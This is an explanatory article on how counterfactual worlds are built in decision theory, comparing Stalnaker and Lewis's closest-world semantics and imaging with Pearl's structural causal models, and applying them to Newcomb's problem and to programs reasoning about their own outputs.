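# Optimal and causal counterfactual worlds for agents reasoning about their own choices

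## Why does an agent need counterfactual worlds, and why is its own choice a hard case?

A counterfactual is a conditional sentence about a hypothetical possibility, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". Philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyse causation, knowledge and free action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) also covers their role in theories of rational choice. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, needs counterfactuals because the agent must compare the consequences of several actions but will take only one. There are two main families of methods for working out those consequences. In the first, the agent picks the best world, by some score, in which it takes the action. In the second, it changes the action and follows the effects through a graph of causes. Both run into problems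 when the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Suppose she takes the $100 because taking the $1 would leave her $99 poorer. Her reason concerns something that never happens, so even a complete record of what does happen would not include how she fares with the $1. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the general point that an agent weighing its options has to determine the consequences of actions it never takes. For each of those actions, it needs a counterfactual world in which it takes that action.

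### Worlds and the function C

A world is a set of sentences that one treats as true together. The actual world is the set of all true sentences. The antecedent of a counterfactual is the sentence one supposes true, here "I take the $1 bill". A counterfactual function C sends each antecedent φ to a world C(φ), the one that would obtain if φ were true. The counterfactual "if φ were true, ψ would be true" holds exactly when ψ belongs to C(φ). An agent that knew C could compare two actions by looking up its payoff in the world C assigns to each. A world may even contain both a sentence and its negation, and programs that reason about their own output need this flexibility.

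Nearly everyone accepts two conditions on C:

- φ belongs to C(φ), so the antecedent holds in its own counterfactual world.
- If φ is in fact true, then C(φ) is the actual world.

The second condition is useful because the antecedent of a "counterfactual" can be true. For example, a doctor may say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, and intend this as evidence that Jones did swallow it.

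The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* calls the two conditions "success" and "strong centering". Strong centering makes a counterfactual true whenever both its parts are true. If it rains today and a coin lands heads, for example, it is true that the coin would land heads if it rained. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Bennett, objected to this and preferred a weaker condition, which requires only that the actual world be among the worlds a true antecedent selects. Walters and Williams have since defended strong centering. The disagreement matters little for C, because C returns a single world. If the actual world must be among those selected, it is the only one, and the two conditions coincide.

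The agent will take one of its options, and for that option the second condition guarantees that C gives the real outcome. For the other options, the conditions require only that the antecedent hold. They leave everything else in the world open, and no observation will ever show whether C is right. Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1947 with the example of a match, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If I had struck the match, it would have lit, provided that oxygen was present and the match was dry. Those facts should carry over to the counterfactual world. The fact that the match did not light should not, even though it is also logically compatible with my striking the match. We want to keep only the facts that would still hold if I had struck the match, but identifying them requires the same counterfactuals we are trying to explain.

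### Newcomb's problem

In a decision problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, a great deal of money depends on what one keeps fixed. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The agent knows all of this.

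| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she in fact takes one box and finds the million. There are then at least two candidates for C("I take both boxes"). In one, the opaque box still holds the million, and she leaves with $1,001,000. In another, the predictor is still right, so the box is empty and she leaves with $1,000. Both worlds contain the antecedent, and neither violates the second condition, which applies only when the antecedent is actually true.

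While she deliberates, the agent does not know which world is actual, so she has to weigh outcomes by their probability. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the probability of each state if she performs the act times the utility of the result. (Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome; here dollars stand in for it.) Decision theorists disagree about the "if". Evidential decision theory uses conditional probability:

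V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here a is the act, s ranges over the states, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

U(a) = Σ P(a > s) · u(a, s)

The expression a > s means "if a were done, s would hold", so P(a > s) is the probability that s belongs to C(a). Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compute the causal probability from a graph, using an intervention that sets the act to a chosen value and leaves unchanged whatever the act does not cause.

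For the evidential formula the relevant states are a full and an empty opaque box, and the predictor's record supplies the probabilities:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Under the causal formula, the agent's choice has no influence on a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. If that box is full with probability p, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

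The causal result matches a simple argument that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Arguments of this form can fail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student argues that studying is wasted effort whether or not he will pass, but overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The argument works for the boxes only if taking both would leave the contents of the opaque box unchanged, which is a claim about C.

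The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) shows that the evidential formula favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy, R, exceeds 0.5005. This calculation assumes that R is still the right probability once the agent has taken account of everything else she knows. Neal discusses a case where it is not. The predictor has asked a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so the evidential formula also favours taking both.

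Neal remarks that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. Neal thinks taking both boxes is right when the predictor works from statistical patterns among people. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that an agent who cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation should take one box even on causal grounds.

### When the agent is sure it will not act

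Conditional probability has a defect even when no predictor is involved. Probability theory defines P(s | a) as P(s & a) / P(a), but only when P(a) is not zero. If an agent is certain that it will not do a, then P(a) and P(s & a) are both 0, so the quotient is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point this out in *Embedded Agency*, their survey of the problems of agents that are part of their own environment.

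Yudkowsky and Soares state evidential decision theory so that acts of probability zero are left out of the comparison, which means an agent who is already certain what she will do has only that act to choose. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, she cannot evaluate taking one, so she takes both. Likewise, she takes one box if she is certain that she will. Her certainty is accurate in either case, though it has nothing to do with the money. Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that suitably extreme priors can lead such an agent to do anything, whatever else she knows about the world.

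Keeping a little uncertainty about one's own act, so that P(a) is small but positive, is not always enough to fix the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on the best action, cosmic rays have compromised the agent and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad for a reason unrelated to what it would achieve.

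The agent with the two bills could make a milder version of the same error. Conditional on her picking up the $1, she probably had a good reason, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had picked it up in her actual situation, she would be poorer.

The causal formula does not divide by P(a), so it can assign a definite value to an act that the agent is sure not to perform, provided that C(a) is a definite world.

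### When the choice is the output of a program

Demski and Garrabrant describe a video game as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. A clever enough player can work out the function's output for any sequence of presses, including those he never makes. He is outside the game, so nothing in the game determines which buttons he presses. An agent that is part of its environment has no such function. Its action is itself a fact about the environment, and an agent that knows the environment well enough knows that fact too.

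The difficulty is clearest for a deterministic agent, which always does the same thing given the same input. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that good decision processes should be deterministic, even in games where the best strategy is to mix actions at random. Such a process can produce only one action for a given input, and Soares and Fallenstein observe that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic environment gives every other action probability zero. The agent may be uncertain about its action while it is still computing, but this uncertainty comes from unfinished calculation, and more thought removes it.

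In a deterministic world, a falling stone had to land where it did, but we can still describe without contradiction a world with a different past, or different laws, in which it lands elsewhere. A program's output is a harder case. Suppose a program A outputs "two boxes" when given a description of Newcomb's problem. This follows by calculation, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 does. Logicians can code programs and their runs as numbers, which turns "A outputs 'one box'" into a sentence about numbers. That sentence is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159", and no change to the past or to the laws of physics would make it true.

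Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it makes this precise. Its axioms cover counting up by one, addition, multiplication and induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of logic. A sentence is provable in PA if some proof ends with it.

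A sentence can be true but unprovable in PA. Kurt Gödel showed that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. But if a program halts, PA can prove what it outputs, because one can write out the run step by step and turn it into a proof. PA therefore proves "A outputs 'two boxes'" and refutes "A outputs 'one box'". Soares and Fallenstein consider agents that choose by searching for proofs in PA about what each action leads to, and such an agent may itself find this refutation.

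C still has to return a world for the refuted sentence, and by the first condition that world contains the sentence. No consistent world that keeps the axioms of arithmetic can contain it. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so if the world kept those axioms and contained all the consequences of its members, it would contain both "I get $1,000,000" and "I get $0", and the agent could not read a payoff from it. A useful world for the untaken action must therefore omit some of those consequences or give up part of arithmetic, and the two basic conditions don't determine what to leave out.

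A counterfactual with a mathematical antecedent of this sort is called a logical counterfactual. Philosophers use the wider term counterpossible for any counterfactual whose antecedent could not be true. Demski and Garrabrant note that the need for such counterfactuals rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. An agent can't safely use ordinary implication instead, because correct proofs about itself can then lead it to choose the worse action.

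Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that whether an agent has to suppose the impossible depends on how one reads the phrase "my decision algorithm". If the phrase names one fixed function, a different output is mathematically impossible. If it means whichever algorithm the agent happens to run, there are consistent worlds in which the agent runs a different algorithm that outputs "one box". The second reading suits most people, because they do not know which function describes their decisions and can treat that ignorance as ordinary uncertainty in the calculation. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as a person who learns their algorithm after years of therapy or brain scans. The first reading fits best when a program has access to its own source code and is certain that it would run the same function whatever the output.

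## How is a counterfactual world built by choosing the best one?

Given an antecedent φ, the optimal construction takes every world that contains φ, ranks those worlds by some score, and defines C(φ) as the highest-ranked one. The score usually measures how closely a world resembles the actual world, so the best world by this ranking need not be the best for the agent. For example, she wins in some of the worlds where she buys a lottery ticket, but her winnings do not raise those worlds in the ranking. Her preferences matter only afterwards, when she compares the worlds that C returns for her different options.

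### One closest world

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, begins with a test for whether to believe a conditional, adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. You add the antecedent to your beliefs, change whatever else you must to keep them consistent, and check whether the consequent now holds. To define when a conditional is true, Stalnaker replaces these beliefs with a possible world. The conditional is true if its consequent is true in the world where the antecedent is true and as little else as possible differs from the actual world.

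He writes the choice of world as a selection function f(A, α), where A is the antecedent and α is the world from which one starts. When α is the actual world, f does the job of C. It has to satisfy four conditions:

1. A is true in f(A, α).
2. f(A, α) is the "absurd world", in which every sentence is true, only if A is impossible.
3. If A is true in α, then f(A, α) = α.
4. If B is true in f(B′, α) and B′ is true in f(B, α), then f(B, α) = f(B′, α).

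Conditions 1 and 3 are the two basic conditions on C from the previous section. Condition 4 ensures that all the choices fit a single ranking. Suppose f selects world w for B and world v for B′, and both sentences are true in both worlds. If w and v were different, each would have to rank above the other, because each was available when f selected the other. So w and v must be the same world.

Stalnaker introduced the absurd world to handle impossible antecedents. It is little use to a program reasoning about an output it cannot produce, because the program would receive every payoff at once in that world.

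The construction explains why a true counterfactual can become false when something is added to its antecedent. Veltman's example in *Counterfactuals, the standard theory* is that my coffee would have tasted better if I had put sugar in it, but not if I had put in sugar and diesel oil. The closest world with sugar in the coffee has no diesel oil in it, so the longer antecedent leads to a different world. C may likewise give a different world when an agent describes one of its options in more detail.

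### Ties and missing limits

Stalnaker's version requires a single closest world. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, objects that there may be ties. Suppose the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are French may be as close as one where both are Italian. Lewis therefore counts a counterfactual as true when its consequent holds in all the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. If there is a tie, it is false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian, but true that they would have been either both French or both Italian.

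There may also be no closest world at all. Lewis considers the supposition that he is over 7 feet tall. If he is 7 + ε feet tall in some world, there is another in which he is 7 + ε/2 feet tall, which is nearer his actual height. The series never ends. His final analysis avoids the problem by comparing worlds in pairs. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer than every world with A but without C. (It also holds, trivially, when no world under consideration contains A.)

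Another remedy Lewis mentions is to add an impossible world at the limit of the series. This is a set of sentences that cannot all be true in any possible world, although any finite number of them are true together in some possible world. He would accept an impossible world only as a set of sentences or propositions, and a world need not be more than that in the logical setting.

For C to return exactly one world whenever some world contains the antecedent, it is enough that the ordering of worlds meets these requirements:

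- **Transitivity:** if x is at least as close as y, and y is at least as close as z, then x is at least as close as z.
- **Totality:** of any two worlds, at least one is at least as close as the other.
- **No ties:** two different worlds are never equally close.
- **Limit assumption:** no series of worlds gets closer and closer without end.

Strong centering adds that the actual world comes first. Lewis accepts transitivity, totality and centering, but rejects the other two. Totality is also disputable, because two worlds can resemble the actual world in different respects that can't be compared on a common scale. With finitely many worlds, as in most decision problems, the limit assumption holds automatically, but ties can still occur.

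### Imaging

An agent who does not know which world is actual needs a ranking for each world that might be. Write C_w(a) for the world closest to w in which she does a. Imaging is a way of revising her probabilities on the supposition that she does a. Each world in which she does something else passes its whole probability to its own closest a-world, and each a-world keeps what it has. The new probability of a world v is therefore

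P_a(v) = Σ P(w), summed over all worlds w for which C_w(a) = v.

In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) credits the idea to Lewis and contrasts it with ordinary conditional probability. Conditioning also removes the worlds in which the agent does not do *a*, but it divides their probability among all the remaining worlds in proportion to the probability each already had, regardless of which world the probability came from.

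Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes how Howard Sobel and James Joyce use imaging to define causal expected utility:

U(a) = Σ P_a(v) · u(v)

When every world has a single closest a-world, this gives the same result as the formula with P(a > s) in the previous section. After imaging, the probability of a state s is the total original probability of the worlds whose closest a-world contains s. Those are exactly the worlds where "if a were done, s would hold" is true.

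The older formula fails when worlds tie for best. Gallow imagines someone offering you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land, so in every world it is false that you would lose $99 if you took the bet, and also false that you would lose $100. Both counterfactuals then have probability zero, and the formula values the bet at $0, the same as refusing it. Imaging can instead split each world's probability between the tied outcomes, and an even split values the bet at −$99.50. Pearl divides the probability among tied worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities, and he shows that ranking worlds by their shared past then gives the same result as an intervention in a causal graph.

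### Ranking the worlds in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent takes both boxes, as the predictor expected. The opaque box is empty and she leaves with $1,000. There are two serious candidates for C("I take one box"):

| World | Prediction | Opaque box | Is the predictor right? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prediction | Two boxes | Empty | No | $0 |
| Accurate predictor | One box | Full | Yes | $1,000,000 |

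If the ranking puts past facts first, the old-prediction world is closest, because the prediction and the contents of the box are already in the past. If it puts the predictor's reliability first, the accurate-predictor world is closest. In another world, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes but fills the opaque box anyway. This world ranks below the old-prediction world on past facts and below the accurate-predictor world on reliability.

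The choice of ranking also determines the expected utilities while the agent is still undecided. Say she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever she chooses. The table shows where each world's probability goes when she images on taking one box. The last column assumes a ranking on which the predictor is right in the closest world exactly when it was right in the original world.

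| World | Probability | Prediction held fixed | Predictor's success or failure held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | Stays | Stays |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | Stays | Stays |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | One box, full | One box, empty |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | One box, empty | One box, full |

If the prediction is held fixed, the opaque box is full with probability 0.5 whichever act she supposes, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If the predictor's success or failure is held fixed instead, the box is full with probability 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. The values are then $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under evidential decision theory. Both calculations use the same formula for causal expected utility and differ only in the ranking of worlds.

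The second ranking involves backtracking, since supposing a different choice changes an earlier prediction. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, notes that many people take the solution to Newcomb's problem to depend on whether such backtracking is acceptable. John Martin Fischer disagreed, holding that someone could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes, because both boxes contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone whatever the prediction was. Carlson argues that this defence fails. The table suggests why it is hard to sustain, since someone who accepts that the opaque box would have been full if she had taken only that box has accepted that she would have been richer.

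Gibbard and Harper's version of causal decision theory excludes backtracking. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that, as a result, "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted it" has to be false for an agent who will in fact take both boxes, even if the predictor is always right. The paper argues that English speakers probably don't use the sentence this way, because they often backtrack when interpreting counterfactuals about the past.

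Lewis argues that backtracking counterfactuals are a poor guide to decisions even when English allows them. He imagines being convinced that stroking his cat Bruce doesn't affect whether Bruce purrs, but that he would stroke Bruce only when in a certain mood, and that this mood makes Bruce purr by "emotional telepathy". The sentence "if Lewis stroked Bruce, Bruce would purr" is then acceptable on a backtracking reading, but it is no guide to what stroking the cat would achieve.

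### Is the ranking arbitrary?

A critic can object that the result depends entirely on the ranking and that nothing in the construction justifies one ranking over another. Both rankings of the Newcomb worlds satisfy Stalnaker's four conditions. Stalnaker says that these conditions are far from enough to single out one selection function, and he leaves the criteria for ordering worlds as a "pragmatic problem" about how people apply conditionals.

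Lewis replies that counterfactuals are vague, so an accurate theory of them should be equally vague. Context narrows the choice. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) discusses Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still angry, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts both conclusions, each in its own context. He thinks people ordinarily hold the past fixed and allow backtracking only when something in the conversation prompts it, such as an explicit argument like this one.

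For the ordinary contexts he also proposes definite priorities, in response to an objection by Kit Fine. Suppose President Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles. There would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and the signal fails seems much more like ours than a world devastated by war, so a theory based on similarity appears to give the wrong answer. Lewis concludes that everyday impressions of similarity are the wrong ones to use. He works backwards from counterfactuals whose truth is clear and arrives at this order of importance:

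1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

If the laws are deterministic, Nixon's pressing the button requires one small violation of law. Stopping the signal requires another, and it does not restore an exact match with the actual world, because Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and its click is still on tape. The world with the war therefore ranks higher.

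The same priorities rank the old-prediction world above the accurate-predictor world in Newcomb's problem. The old-prediction world can match the actual world exactly until shortly before the agent chooses, whereas the accurate-predictor world must already differ when the predictor makes its prediction. The predictor's reliability counts for much less, because it is not a law of nature and a predictor with a 99% record is sometimes wrong.

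This answers the objection that any ranking is acceptable, but it does not settle Newcomb's problem. Lewis chose his priorities to fit counterfactuals that people agree on, and people disagree about the Newcomb counterfactuals. Someone who takes one box can accept the priorities for Nixon's button and still deny that they apply to her decision. Lewis also needs the premise that agents should decide using counterfactuals about what their acts influence. The example of the cat is meant to support that premise.

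The priorities also face counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. This judgment assumes that the coin would still have landed heads, but that is a particular fact from after the supposed change, and Lewis's fourth priority gives such facts little or no weight. Lewis admitted that different cases seem to require different answers about how much weight these facts should get, and that he did not know why.

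Veltman explains which facts to keep, using an example from Pavel Tichý. Jones always wears his hat in bad weather, and in fine weather he wears it or leaves it at random. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing it. It would be wrong to conclude that he would have worn it if the weather had been fine. But if Jones tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to wear the hat in fine weather, and today's toss came up in favor of wearing it, the conclusion is right. According to Veltman, when we give up a fact in order to suppose that the antecedent is true, we also give up whatever depended on that fact, and keep as many independent facts as we can. In the original case, Jones wears his hat only because the weather is bad, so we give up the fact that he is wearing it. The result of the coin toss does not depend on the weather, so we keep it. To apply this rule to Newcomb's problem, we must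 first know whether the prediction depends on the choice.

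## How is a counterfactual world built by following causes?

To build a counterfactual world by following causes, one first writes down which facts depend on which others, then supposes a change in one fact and lets the change spread only to the facts that depend on it. Judea Pearl gave the method its best-known form, which uses systems of equations. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, traces equations of this kind to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s.

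### Causal models

Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, defines a causal model by three components:

- Background variables, which get their values from outside the model.
- Modelled variables, which get their values from inside it.
- One equation for each modelled variable, which gives its value once all the other variables have theirs.

In Halpern's example, a forest may burn because lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. The variables L, M and F equal 1 if there is lightning, a dropped match or a fire, respectively, and 0 otherwise. A background variable U determines L and M. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation for the fire is F = max(L, M), the larger of the two values. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is F = min(L, M), the smaller of the two.

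The equations also determine a graph. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, draw an arrow from X to Y if changing X changes Y under at least one setting of all the other variables. In this example, arrows run from U to L and M, and from L and M to F. Each equation works in only one direction. F = max(L, M) describes how the fire responds to lightning, but the equation for L does not contain F.

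A model is recursive if its modelled variables can be ordered so that each equation uses only background variables and earlier variables. Solving the equations in that order gives exactly one solution for each setting of the background variables. The solution gives every variable a value, so it describes a world. If the equations form a loop, there may not be a unique solution. For example, if X and Y can each be 0 or 1 and the equations are X = Y and Y = X, both variables may be 0 or both may be 1, and the model does not determine which. Some loops still have a unique solution. In Halpern's example, the equations are X = Y and Y = −X, the possible values are −1, 0 and 1, and the only solution is X = Y = 0.

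### Intervening on a variable

To find out what would have happened if X had been x, one intervenes on X. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives three steps:

1. Use what you know about the actual world to work out the background.
2. Replace the equation for X by X = x, and leave every other equation as it is.
3. Keep the same background and solve the new equations in order.

If the evidence is consistent with several backgrounds, the first step assigns each a probability, and the third step produces a result for each.

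Suppose lightning struck, the arsonist dropped a match and the forest burned. To find what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for the match, M, with M = 0. The background is unchanged, so lightning still strikes, and we only have to work out whether the forest still burns.

| | Either is enough: F = max(L, M) | Both are needed: F = min(L, M) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world: L = 1, M = 1 | Fire | Fire |
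| Match removed: L = 1, M = 0 | Fire | No fire |

The two models agree on everything that actually happened, but their equations give different counterfactual worlds. The equations also block inferences from effects to causes. If we intervene to put the fire out by setting F = 0, the values for the lightning and the match don't change in either model.

Pearl's *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* gives a second example, which shows why the first step matters. A captain signals if a court orders an execution. Two riflemen, A and B, shoot if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if either of them shoots. We learn that the prisoner is dead and ask whether he would be alive if A had not shot. We can infer from his death that the court gave the order. If we then intervene to stop A from shooting, the captain still signals, B still shoots, and the prisoner still dies.

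The same model distinguishes seeing from doing. If we see A shoot, we can conclude that the captain signalled and that B shot too. If A decides to shoot without a signal, B still does not shoot, because A's decision does not influence the captain.

### Three axioms

Galles and Pearl stated general rules that interventions obey. Y_x(u) = y means "if X were set to x, Y would be y", where u is the background. Two letters in the subscript mean that we set two variables at once. The examples use the forest where lightning or a match alone is enough to start a fire, and both are present.

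- **Effectiveness:** X_xw(u) = x. A variable that we set to a value has that value. If we remove the match, there is no match.
- **Composition:** if W_x(u) = w and Y_x(u) = y, then Y_xw(u) = y. Forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. Without the match, lightning would strike and the forest would burn, so the forest would also burn if we removed the match and forced the lightning to strike.
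- **Reversibility:** if Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y. If W = w would lead to Y = y, and Y = y would lead to W = w, then Y would be y without our setting either of them. With the match removed, forcing lightning gives a fire, and forcing a fire leaves the lightning in place, so removing the match alone leaves a fire.

The first two axioms imply the two basic conditions on C. Effectiveness implies that the antecedent is true in its own counterfactual world. Composition implies that if we set only W, and set it to its actual value, we get the actual world.

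Reversibility is less obvious, but in a recursive model it follows from composition, because at least one of Y and W has no influence on the other. If W does not influence Y, setting W to w made no difference, so Y would have been y anyway. If Y does not influence W, W would have been w anyway. By composition, setting it to w then changes nothing, so Y would again have been y. The axiom also needs Y and W to be different variables, a condition Halpern added. If they were the same, both premises would reduce to "if Y were set to y, Y would be y", which is always true, and the axiom would imply that every variable already had every value.

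Halpern proved that these three axioms, together with propositional logic and the requirement that each variable take exactly one value, are enough to derive every statement that holds in all models whose equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. Closest worlds need not satisfy reversibility.

### Intervening on the choice in Newcomb's problem

The usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't say how the predictor works, so a modeller has to fill in some of the causes. A simple model has two background variables. K is the agent's character at the time when the predictor studied her, either "one-boxer" or "two-boxer", and E records whether the predictor makes an error. The equations are:

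- Prediction: the choice that fits K, or the opposite choice if the predictor makes an error.
- Opaque box: $1,000,000 if the prediction is one box, and $0 otherwise.
- Act: the choice that fits K.
- Payoff: the contents of the opaque box, plus $1,000 if she takes both.

The agent's character influences both the prediction and the act, but no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. An intervention on the act removes the arrow from her character to her act and leaves the rest of the model alone. There are four possible backgrounds:

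| Character | Error? | Prediction | Payoff if we set the act to one box | Payoff if we set the act to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | No | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-boxer | Yes | Both | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | No | Both | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | Yes | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every row, just as it does under the causal formula. Pearl says a rational agent should maximise expected utility under interventions, and identifies this rule with causal decision theory.

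The agent in our earlier example took both boxes and found the opaque one empty. Her act shows that she is a two-boxer, and the empty box shows that the predictor made no error. If we set her act to taking one box, the prediction stays the same, and we get the old-prediction world of the previous section.

We can also reach the accurate-predictor world in this model, but only by keeping all the equations and changing the background so that she was a one-boxer all along. Halpern and Pass report an argument by von Kügelgen and colleagues that some counterfactuals work this way, with the causal laws carried over to the counterfactual world and the background conditions free to differ. An intervention on her act instead keeps the background and breaks one law, the one that connects her character to her act. The two candidates for C("I take one box") therefore differ in whether they change the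 background or break a law, and the model alone does not determine which is right for a decision.

### Why start from equations?

Pearl thinks counterfactuals should rest on mechanisms, with any ranking of worlds at most an afterthought. In *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, Pearl objects that Lewis's ranking gives sensible answers only if it respects causal laws, so explaining causes by counterfactuals is somewhat circular. Pearl also finds Lewis's list of priorities rather post hoc. An intervention needs no such list for Nixon's button. We set the button to "pressed" and leave the equations for the signal and the missiles unchanged, so there is a war. If someone has also disconnected the switch, that is a second change, which the antecedent does not require.

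Equations are also far more compact. Twenty variables with two values each describe 1,048,576 worlds, and the optimal construction may need a separate ranking for each world one could start from. A causal model needs at most twenty equations. Pearl uses this to explain how people agree so quickly about counterfactuals. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", although they know little about Oswald or Texas in the 1960s. Pearl concludes that they must share something small and highly structured, but acknowledges that the evidence is mixed on whether people actually think in the way the structural account describes.

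We can answer many questions with the same few equations. Each equation represents a mechanism that keeps working when we interfere with another, so we don't have to list the possible interventions in advance. In the forest model, we can leave each of the three modelled variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Three equations cover all 27 combinations.

Observations can count against a causal model. If a model is recursive and its background variables are independent of one another, its graph implies that certain variables will be statistically independent once we know certain others. The Newcomb model implies that once we know the prediction, the act is independent of the contents of the opaque box. Records of many past players could refute this.

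Such records could not settle the disputed question, though. A rival model could have an arrow from the act to the prediction, so that the predictor somehow responds to what the agent later does. This model implies the same independence and can match the same 99% record. An experiment could distinguish the two models. After the predictor has left, a coin that it could not foresee decides what each player takes. In the first model the predictor's accuracy falls to one half, and in the rival model it stays at 99%. Most people expect the accuracy to fall. But a one-boxer can accept this and reply that the coin has cut the connection between an agent's thinking and her act, and that this connection made her predictable.

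Some philosophers doubt that structural equations are more basic than similarity rankings of worlds. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses a bet that you win if you have placed it and a coin lands heads. The equation is W = B × H, where W (winning), B (betting) and H (heads) are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. On Gallow's account, this equation is correct only if it holds in the closest worlds for each combination of betting and heads, where closeness means overall similarity at the time of the bet and the toss. Similarity then helps to explain why the equation is true, although the equation is still easier to store and test than a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists as an open question whether one can understand structural equations without already understanding counterfactuals. If one can't, Goodman's problem returns.

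Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, question Pearl's approach on different grounds. They represent several worlds in one probability space, give axioms for the probabilities of counterfactuals, and deny that a theory of counterfactuals has to include interventions.

### What the modeller has to supply

The modeler has to choose the variables and the arrows, and in Newcomb's problem that choice determines the answer. If the model has an arrow from the act to the prediction, intervening on the act also changes the prediction, and taking one box has the higher expected payoff, as it does under evidential decision theory. We leave this arrow out because we believe that a choice cannot influence an earlier prediction. That belief is reasonable, but we assume it when we build the model rather than derive it from the calculation.

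The choice of variables also limits which antecedents make sense. One can replace an equation by "X = 1", but not by "X = 1 or X = 2". Pearl notes that the original structural account excludes such "or" antecedents, while the closest-worlds account can handle them. "If she had not taken both boxes" is one of these if she could have taken only the opaque box, only the transparent box, or nothing.

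Another drawback is that an intervention treats the agent's act as if it came from outside the system. Halpern describes an intervention as an "external action" whose own cause the model leaves out. This suits an experimenter who acts on a system from outside, but the agent in Newcomb's problem is part of the system, and her character causes her act. When we set her act to one-boxing, we get a world in which she is still a two-boxer but takes one box, for no reason that the model contains.

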